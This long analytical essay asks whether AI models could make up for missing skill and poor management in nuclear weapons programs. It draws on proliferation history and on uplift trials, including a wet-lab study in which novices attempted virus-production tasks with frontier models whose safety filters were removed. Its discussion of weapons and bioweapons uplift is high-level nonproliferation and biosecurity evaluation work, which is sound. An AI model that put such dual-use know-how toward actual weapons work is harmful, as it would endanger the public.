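# Could AI assistance replace skill and management in nuclear weapons programs?

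## Why nuclear weapons programs fail, and what AI is supposed to change

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Others tried for years to build them and stopped without succeeding, some despite large budgets, imported equipment and foreign documents. Historians blame these failures on missing hands-on skill, bad management or a lack of nuclear material far more often than on a lack of scientific information. AI models can now answer technical questions, diagnose faults and draw up project plans, and some analysts expect them to supply part of what those programs lacked.

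*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by a US Defense Department agency, divides a nuclear weapons program into five stages: research and development; acquisition of source materials, equipment and facilities; production at scale; weaponization, in which engineers turn the material into a usable device; and delivery. Success at one stage does not make up for failure at another.

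Every stage of a nuclear weapons program depends on fissile material, skill and organizational competence. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. The skills of machinists, chemists and electronics technicians matter as much as those of physicists. Organizational competence is an institution's ability to hire, coordinate, report truthfully, correct errors and keep a long project on course. Money and equipment help with all three but don't guarantee any of them.

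Skill rests on both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on in documents, drawings or code. Tacit knowledge is know-how that writing does not fully capture, and people gain it by doing the work or by working beside someone experienced. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi had a political purpose, and his concept linked skill to management from the start. As Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), he feared state planning of science and argued that only people who had practiced research could manage it, because the state could never possess what they knew.

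Dennis illustrates tacit knowledge with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, yet other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody who had worked on one. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate for this reason. But tacit knowledge can become explicit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands"; later, manufacturers built most of the skill into a machine that anyone with modest training could run. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but probably does not stop it. If that is right, a model that supplied such knowledge would mainly save time. That can still allow a program to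 succeed if a war, a discovery or a ruler's impatience would otherwise have ended it first.

A program's binding constraint is the shortage that holds it back at a given moment, so easing any other shortage changes little. For example, a state with excellent designers but no fissile material gains almost nothing from better designers.

### The slowdown since 1970

Many experts expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty producing them. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, estimated that a well-industrialized society could build one in under three years.

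In 2012, the political scientist Jacques Hymans checked such forecasts against the record in the essay *Botching the Bomb* and the book it was based on, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He counted 17 dedicated weapons projects. The seven that began before 1970, in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India, all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three had produced a bomb by 2012 (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), taking about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria had failed, and Iran had worked for a quarter of a century without producing a bomb.

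Hymans's counting rules affect how reliable these numbers are. He measured each program from the government's decision to pursue a bomb until the first successful test, the fielding of an untested weapon, or abandonment. He largely adopted an existing dataset, but removed Argentina, which in his view never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia, because Tito ordered one in 1974. He dated North Korea's success to its 2009 test because he judged the 2006 test a failure. He concedes that all such lists are unreliable, though the others he consulted show the same trend.

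The fall in the success rate is a stronger finding than the 17-year average, which comes from only three widely varying cases. South Africa took about five years, Pakistan about 18 and North Korea about 29. South Africa was faster than the average project of the earlier period, so not every late starter was slow. But most late starters failed, at a time when the relevant science was older and more widely published than ever.

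### Rival explanations

Apart from his own explanation, the one Hymans takes most seriously is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its export controls and its inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He points out that controls and inspections became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments lengthened the control lists and began to enforce them in earnest, but the slowdown began at least 20 years earlier. Controls therefore cannot be the whole cause, though Hymans grants that they contributed, and a program that starts now faces the stricter controls and inspections from its first day.

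Military strikes have a mixed record. An Israeli air raid in 2007 badly set back Syria's effort. But Israel's 1981 attack on the Osiraq reactor pushed Saddam Hussein from vague intentions to a dedicated weapons project, and American bombs in the 1991 Gulf War mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites.

Some analysts instead blame leaders' weak commitment. Hymans replies that they have cause and effect backwards, because leaders lose interest when a program goes badly. He adds that France's project did well despite tepid political support. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), attributes Brazil's limited effort to the lack of a clear motive and suggests that Libya may have valued its program partly as a bargaining chip. Hymans's reply is harder to verify because a half-hearted program and a badly run one can both end in abandonment after a long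 effort, and his count records both as failures.

Wealth and technical experience do not fully explain why some nuclear weapons programs succeed and others fail. China succeeded despite a famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. The first three nuclear powers started with no nuclear experience, whereas most of the countries that sought weapons later had already run a research reactor for years.

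Hymans's own explanation is management. A weapons project depends on the commitment and cooperation of many educated workers, and managers get these by respecting professional autonomy. Even Stalin's police state left its physicists considerable autonomy. Most early projects arose in developed states, but since the mid-1960s most states seeking nuclear weapons have been developing ones. Many of these have weak civil services, and their rulers manage by fear and reward, politicize technical decisions and teach officials to avoid drawing attention to themselves. The extreme type is the neopatrimonial state, which is run through personal loyalty to the ruler and whose institutions cannot protect professionals from interference. Hymans's clearest case is Iraq, where Saddam's son-in-law bullied the scientists under him. China's project, by contrast, had a gifted organizer, Nie Rongzhen, who was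 free to do his job, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of Hymans's book.

Other scholars accept the puzzle more readily than Hymans's explanation for it. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, praise his book warmly, but two of the reviewers had reservations. Matthew Fuhrmann wanted closer attention to alternative explanations, and Gaurav Kampani was not convinced by the evidence that meddling leaders were to blame. Montgomery reads later research as supporting Hymans on the general pattern, because personalist regimes, except military ones, seem to seek the bomb more often and get it less often.

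The dispute matters here because AI would affect each cause of failure differently. It would not protect a program from an air raid, and it would do little if the ruler did not much want a bomb. It might help a program buy what it needs despite export controls, or help officials enforce those controls. It could plausibly ease a shortage of skill. Whether it could ease bad management depends on whether the managers who caused the trouble would take its advice.

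### Four jobs for a model

"AI assistance" covers at least four jobs. As a troubleshooter, a model proposes causes and checks for a problem described to it, such as a machine that keeps failing. As a coach, it guides a technician through an unfamiliar procedure and corrects mistakes. As a planner, it drafts schedules, tracks which tasks depend on others, and flags delays. As a stand-in expert, it supplies the judgment of a specialist the program never had or has lost.

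AI used as a troubleshooter or coach would address a lack of skill. In Bajema and Zarka's survey, specialists thought AI could be useful for troubleshooting uranium enrichment, though poor data and the complexity of the process would limit it. Coaching is harder still because part of the skill is manual. An AI standing in for an expert would do what the Berkeley graduate did for Tuve, and would have to know things that the graduate's professors left out of their papers.

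The AI planner comes closest to organizational competence, but it can't replace a manager's authority. Dennis credits much of the success of the Manhattan Project, the American effort of the Second World War, to the choice of General Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon, to run it. Groves could give orders as well as plan. A model can produce a schedule as good as his, but it can't make a contractor or a rival department follow it.

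None of the four jobs directly produces fissile material. A model can only help people better run a plant they already have or are building.

### Replacement or acceleration

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that large language models may soon replace much of the skilled staff that building a bomb has always required. In their worst case, leading models rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, mainly by compressing tacit knowledge. Developers push general models to master mathematics, coding and science because those abilities earn money, and the same abilities carry over to weapons work, so nobody has to build a system for that purpose. Allison and Herzog also expect weak states to absorb AI more easily than they absorbed earlier imported technology. Because commercial AI is so widespread, most states will already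 have people who use it well, much as Ukraine already had the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations.

Montgomery expects AI to have a small net effect. He argues that before a technology changes anything, users must gain access to it, put it to work, rebuild existing systems around it, and keep the advantage while opponents react. Access is easy, but the later stages are hindered by the need for tacit knowledge, poor governance and limited absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge or equipment. Bajema and Zarka reach a similar view from their survey and interviews, and call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser." They judge that states with existing expertise and resources gain the most, and that fissile material, hands-on skill and organization remain barriers. Several of their experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic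 technical questions probably couldn't use the answers.

The two sides disagree partly about tacit knowledge and partly about institutions. A model trained on enough related material may be able to reconstruct what craftsmen know if most of it is merely unwritten. But if much of it depends on touch and practice, craftsmen will still need an apprenticeship, though a model can shorten it. On institutions, Allison and Herzog's reply answers only half of Montgomery's argument, because a population comfortable with AI removes one obstacle to using it but does not make frightened officials report failed tests.

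Neither forecast is based on evidence from a weapons program that used AI. For each core nuclear question, the survey collected opinions from 20 to 42 people, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The study dates from September 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that robotics, or models that match human knowledge in every field, could change their conclusion. There is also little public research. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) observed that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because progress seems to require specialist expertise and access to classified information.

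### A counterfactual test

Another approach is to imagine each past program with the AI models of late 2026 added and its materials, staff and politics unchanged. The questions are then what most limited the program, whether any of the four jobs would have eased that limit, and what would have held the program back next. This test assumes that the program gets full use of a capable model, which developers' restrictions are meant to prevent, so its answers are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

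A hypothetical example shows why the last question matters. Suppose a program needs eight years to produce its fissile material and five to learn how to build the device, and does both at the same time. An AI model that cuts the five years to two does not shorten the program, because the material still takes eight. Now suppose that five of the eight years of production were spent on machinery that kept breaking down, and that a model cuts those five to two. Production then takes five years and the program finishes three years sooner. Any further gain would require faster work on the device as well. A lack of fissile material can therefore result from a lack of skill, and a history that records only the missing material will not show whether it did.

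The shortages are seldom separate, though the arithmetic assumes they are. Bad managers drive out skilled people and spoil the work of those who stay. In such a program, an AI model might keep repairing damage that the managers continue to cause.

This kind of exercise cannot prove that a failed program would have succeeded with AI. Each program ran only once, and historians disagree about what held it back and work from incomplete records. Holding politics fixed is also artificial. A ruler who trusted AI might set even shorter deadlines or start a project he would otherwise have thought hopeless, while inspectors and intelligence services would have the same models.

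The test also tends to exaggerate what AI would add today. Uplift means the improvement over what people achieve with the tools they already have. An engineer in the 1980s had a library and a telephone, while a 2026 model draws on decades of science published after most of these programs ran. A present-day program already has that science, along with search engines and modern design software, so a model that would have transformed work in 1985 may add much less now.

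## Livermore, the Soviet Union and Britain: what documents alone could not transfer

Long before AI models, weapons programs could get written expertise from outside, whether it was stolen, recalled from memory or taken from another laboratory's files. After 1945 the Soviet Union, Britain and a new American laboratory at Livermore, California, all tried to build on the work of Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. They make a rough natural experiment because each received different help. The Soviets had documents but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. The British had Los Alamos veterans but few of the records. Livermore had the records and a supply of fissile material, but few experienced designers. The Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi compared the three in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

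### The Soviet copy

Soviet intelligence knew of Western atomic bomb research by September 1941, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their argument. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German émigré physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the papers later that year. His group had excellent physicists and Stalin's highest priority, and was already working on its own design, but it decided that copying a proven weapon was safer.

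The Soviet copy of the American bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Most of what the papers lacked was engineering. Officials wondered why Khariton wanted as many as 70 people for the design center, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the experimental work. The scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the program brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy.

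Khariton had an obvious interest in crediting his own staff. The documents did save effort of another kind, because together with the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in 1945, they gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The four years also reflect the need to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated, not only what the documents failed to convey. If producing the plutonium would have taken four years anyway, perfect instructions for the bomb would not have led to an earlier test.

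### The British veterans

More than twenty British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the British mission had left its written records behind. Its former members compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. Fuchs was especially useful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the project and he had kept some papers.

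The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But as MacKenzie and Spinardi show, they had not worked on every part of the project, and people who knew what a finished component should be like often did not know how it had been made. They had also left behind the files containing the numerical results of many experiments. British staff therefore repeated the experiments and invented production techniques, which the factory workers had to practice until they mastered them. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The bomb Britain tested that October, five years after the project began, was no longer a copy of the American one, because William Penney, who led the project, had to change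 the design over safety worries.

Dennis points out that the Soviet Union started with Fuchs's documents and Britain with Fuchs himself. Britain's program still took a year longer, when it should have been faster if people with tacit knowledge mattered most. Britain had fewer resources for producing fissile material, and other government departments resisted releasing skilled staff. These shortages made its experience of Los Alamos less useful.

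Pakistan's later experience looks similar. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a weapon that had already worked, yet Pakistani engineers took several years to master it. Dennis judges that the design hardly sped up their program.

### Livermore's failed tests

Of the three cases, Livermore comes closest to isolating design skill, because it could draw on the American stock of fissile material. The laboratory opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearances could read Los Alamos's records. Working with Los Alamos in person was harder, because its staff resented criticism from Livermore's founder, Edward Teller. Few of Livermore's recruits had designed a weapon. The core was about forty people from Berkeley, about half of them physicists with recent doctorates.

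Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, were fizzles, explosions far weaker than planned. The first left its tower standing, and Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep before photographers from Los Alamos could record it, but they were too slow. A hydrogen bomb test a year later released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first success in March 1955.

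Dennis takes Livermore's fizzles as evidence that competent professionals with full access to classified information can still lack the skill to make a weapon. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its designers wanted a completely different kind of weapon and used unfamiliar materials, and an untried design can fail even when its designers are experienced. In addition, the first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all seem to have worked, although none of those countries had Livermore's access to American files. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their view.

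Livermore's staff never tried to reproduce a Los Alamos bomb from the records, so the fizzles do not show whether they could have. Inexperience may still have influenced which designs they chose. In the mature laboratories, senior designers reviewed every proposal, and one Livermore designer later estimated that perhaps one idea in twenty reached a nuclear test. In 1953 Livermore had few people who could tell a promising new idea from a hopeless one, and its staff seem to have learned to do this partly through their failures.

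### The case for "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued more broadly that humanity could, in a sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built them for perhaps two generations, the people who knew how would die without successors. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb, because the documents they left would not be enough to build one.

They used the history of Los Alamos as well as the record of later programs. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for six theorists and twelve experimentalists, plus assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the physics was ready at the start, but the engineering still had to be worked out.

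They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, most of them American. By then designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on what they called judgment, a sense of which results to trust. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured energy came within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

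The interviewees said that a new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis likewise says that American laboratories take roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. He estimates that only 50 people were at that level even at the height of the Cold War. The interviews suggest that the number of designers peaked at about 80 around 1976, and that there were about 50 good ones in the late 1980s. Neither count includes the machinists and assemblers, who had skills of their own.

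These witnesses had reasons to stress their own importance. Some were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, and most had worked on sophisticated weapons that allow much less margin for error than a first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. But they concede that a later program knows from the start that a bomb is possible and can recruit people with relevant skills from civilian nuclear power. They also could not rule out a shorter route to a crude weapon for a group that had somehow obtained fissile material. Almost every program also had to produce its own material, so we cannot tell from the historical record how long design takes on its own.

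The more recent *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. Dennis concludes that for a state trying to build its first bomb, a lack of tacit knowledge mainly causes delay, which can give diplomacy time to work.

### Evidence that beginners can go far

In spring 1964 Livermore began its own test of how far published science could take a beginner. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon for an imaginary small country without using classified information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Managers had expected the Nth Country Experiment to last one year. It ended in spring 1967, after about three person-years of work, according to the National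 Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of it. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told the physicists afterward that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

This is good evidence that capable people can produce a plausible paper design from explicit knowledge alone. But Frank placed all three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three would have succeeded. They also had Livermore's computers for their calculations. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8: Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), stresses that they did not build a bomb. They never had to produce fissile material or manufacture a single part, which is where the Soviet and British teams met most of their difficulties.

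The argument of R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, is more far-reaching because it concerns fissile material. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine used in large numbers to enrich uranium. He concludes that nearly any state could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help, based on the history of about twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. The wartime American enrichment plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, according to a passage by Kemp quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant.

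The small teams in Kemp's cases may have acquired tacit knowledge as they worked, so the cases do not show that such work can be done without it. Engineers who can run a machine, see it fail and build another learn faster than designers who must wait for a nuclear test. But the cases suggest that a program can often manage without foreign experts. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They educated their own scientists and sent many of the first generation abroad for training. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

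Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research and development program. He said in *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, that internal political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq. On that view, an AI model that supplied only technical skill would have eased the less serious of their shortages. But he adds that technical barriers can make institutional weaknesses worse, so technical help might still have reduced those weaknesses somewhat.

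### What a conversation could add

How much a conversational model could add to documents depends on why the knowledge is missing from them. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and most skilled work involves all three.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the examples of an expert who keeps it secret and one who does not realize the learner needs it. Much of what the laser builders learned from one another was relational.

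Here a model has an advantage over a manual, whose writer has to guess what readers will not know. A model can prompt users to describe what they did and fit its answer to the fault they report. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about centrifuges but lost many machines before they traced the cause to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. The mistake probably delayed them by weeks. A model might well have suggested the cause sooner, because ordinary precision manufacturing has similar problems.

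A model can also give feedback on ideas. In the Nth Country Experiment, the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow would reveal information. A model that comments on every proposal gives a beginner some of the guidance that this rule withheld, if it knows enough for its comments to be useful.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that models learn from written text, whereas scientists at the frontier of a field decide what to believe largely by talking within closed groups. They describe gravitational-wave physicists who set aside a professionally written fringe paper, partly because they did not recognize its author or journal. Weapons laboratories are even more closed, and much of what they write is secret. Collins and Thorne also attribute models'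 improvement on a well-known probability puzzle to new human writing about it or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. That is hard to accept as a general explanation given what the models of late 2026 can do, and a model that reasons well can work out things that nobody has written down.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. But that would not give a model unpublished measurements, such as the results the British left at Los Alamos.

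In the Soviet case, a model could have sped up the repeated calculations and warned physicists about production problems they had never encountered. The test would have come sooner only if the plutonium had been ready sooner. In Britain, a model could have filled some gaps between the veterans' specialties, but it could not have made other departments release their staff. At Livermore, it might have served as the missing senior reviewer, but nobody had yet tested the kind of weapons Livermore wanted to build, so there would have been little evidence for predicting that they would fail.

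Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. In one step of American weapons production, people judged the state of a metal surface better by eye than with any instrument engineers tried. An AI model can coach technicians in such work, but they still have to practice. Researchers have begun to measure how much time AI coaching saves in trials in other fields.

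Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and as far as Collins can foresee, nobody will be able to make it explicit. In one of his examples, machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much variation in the finished product is acceptable. Weapons designers make similar judgments. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 reports of parts with small defects each month for each weapon system, and decided which defects mattered. An AI model could assess every report, but in a new program it would have no established practice to learn from, and few people could tell whether its assessments were right.

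Designers ultimately check their judgment against real tests. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958, and laboratory veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people then began to trust their computer programs too much, especially as senior colleagues left. After testing resumed, an explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of aging, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. Those computer programs drew on years of test results, while a first-time weapons program would have none of its own to check an AI model's advice against.

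## Trials of AI coaching in laboratories, workplaces and schools

No public trial has tested AI coaching in nuclear weapons work. The closest measured evidence comes from biology, where researchers had beginners work in a real laboratory and compared those who could consult language models with those who had only the internet. Trials in customer support and schools provide further evidence about who benefits from a model's help and under what conditions.

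### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, most of them undergraduates, took part in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They faced five tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked.

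A statistician assigned the participants to two groups at random. The 76 people in the control group could search the web and watch videos, while network filters blocked language models. The other 77 could do the same and also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. Both groups first took a four-hour course in using language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

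Four participants with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had an effect in between. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40 percent of the model group and 19 percent of the control group would finish. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

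Partial progress is more informative. In the model group, 69 percent learned to keep a cell culture growing, against 55 percent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that the models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit, and a threefold benefit is very unlikely.

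The result surprised people who had judged the models by their exam scores. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose staff took part in the trial, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the group using the models would complete the core tasks.

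METR suspects that such trials may understate what a model can do, because they also measure how well the participants use it. Some people in the model group barely used the models, and 40 percent never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while the model group became less convinced of its help.

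### Bad advice as well as unpracticed hands

The low completion rates could mean that beginners lacked manual skill, or that the models gave them wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the RAND research institute, tried to distinguish between these explanations by reviewing the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. They published their analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in November 2026. The task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a screen, so a model should have been most useful there.

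Sixty people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had the wrong materials, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate for the manual part of the task may have been as high as 41 percent, about twice the rate based on the original count.

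If the other 31 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose their materials well may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures. Hong and colleagues had noticed that people with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones.

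Better models can correct this kind of mistake, because choosing materials depends on explicit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors they found and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect larger gains in future trials. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method still failed or ran out of time, and better advice about materials would not have helped them.

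### Evidence on newer models

AI developers replace their models faster than researchers can complete hands-on trials. METR says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Much of the evidence on late-2026 models therefore comes from tests that involve no laboratory work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which beginners wrote laboratory plans with the company's new model, Beam, or with an existing one, Kimi K3. Those who used Beam scored lower. Reflection acknowledges that a written plan does not measure laboratory skill or troubleshooting, and says that its laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

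Other developers test whether models can interpret what happens in a laboratory, which an AI coach watching through a camera would need to do. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Earlier tests mostly used images that scientists had selected for publication, whereas everyday work produces failed experiments and unclear images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the models still have weaknesses.

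Deciding what to do next seems to be harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 tasks built from real records of drug discovery and genomics work. Each model received the records up to a decision and proposed what to do next, and the researchers graded the proposal against what the laboratory actually decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores may be somewhat too low, because a laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one. But the weakness matters if a model has to replace an expert, because a new program may have nobody who can supply the hint.

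AI assistance already produces large gains on work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of biology problems. The beginners with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than beginners using them.

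When AI speeds up work on a screen, physical work can become the bottleneck, and there are signs of this in ordinary science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report in which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Still, a weapons program with few machines and few chances to test would probably reach this bottleneck sooner than a university laboratory.

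### How a customer-support assistant spread good practice

The best-known evidence that AI can pass on unwritten skill comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software product management. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the assistant did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour on average.

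The assistant's training could explain this pattern, since it learned from recorded conversations that included those of the best agents. Its suggested replies taught weaker agents habits they had lacked but resembled what the best agents already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also interprets the economists' evidence as consistent with an AI that spreads the practices of capable workers. In this setting, a model made some relational tacit knowledge available to people who had never worked beside those who held it, without anyone having to interview the experts or write a manual.

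The conditions were unusually favorable. A support agent's work consists of conversation, so a recording captures most of the skill. The company had thousands of conversations, and it was soon clear whether each one had solved the customer's problem, so the training data could link what an agent did to how well it worked.

Nuclear weapons work provides few records of expert work and little quick feedback for an AI coach to learn from. A machinist's recorded words leave out most of what the machinist does. Bajema and Zarka stress that AI tools need large volumes of relevant, representative data, and that people must turn an activity into data before such tools can affect it directly. A first-time program has no expert workers to record, and the states that have such workers keep the records secret. Feedback is also slow, because workers may discover a faulty part only months later, in an assembly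 that several other groups have worked on.

Some parts of a program are more like customer support. A plant with many identical machines generates a steady record of faults and repairs, and technicians soon find out whether a repair has worked. An assistant trained on that record could spread the methods of the best shift to the others. But the plant has to run well on at least some shifts before the assistant has good practice to copy, so this kind of assistance would help a program that has started to succeed more than one that cannot get started.

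In the Alibaba experiment, AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how often they resolved the underlying problem, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. A model could similarly help a technician write clearer reports and ask better questions without helping the technician fix the machine.

### AI tutors

Tutoring is in some ways a closer comparison than customer support, because a technician learning a craft has to remember the lesson and apply it later, while a support agent can use a suggested reply at once.

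Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used an AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons, aiming for 12 hours in total. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The tutor's developer helped run the trial but had registered the plan in advance.

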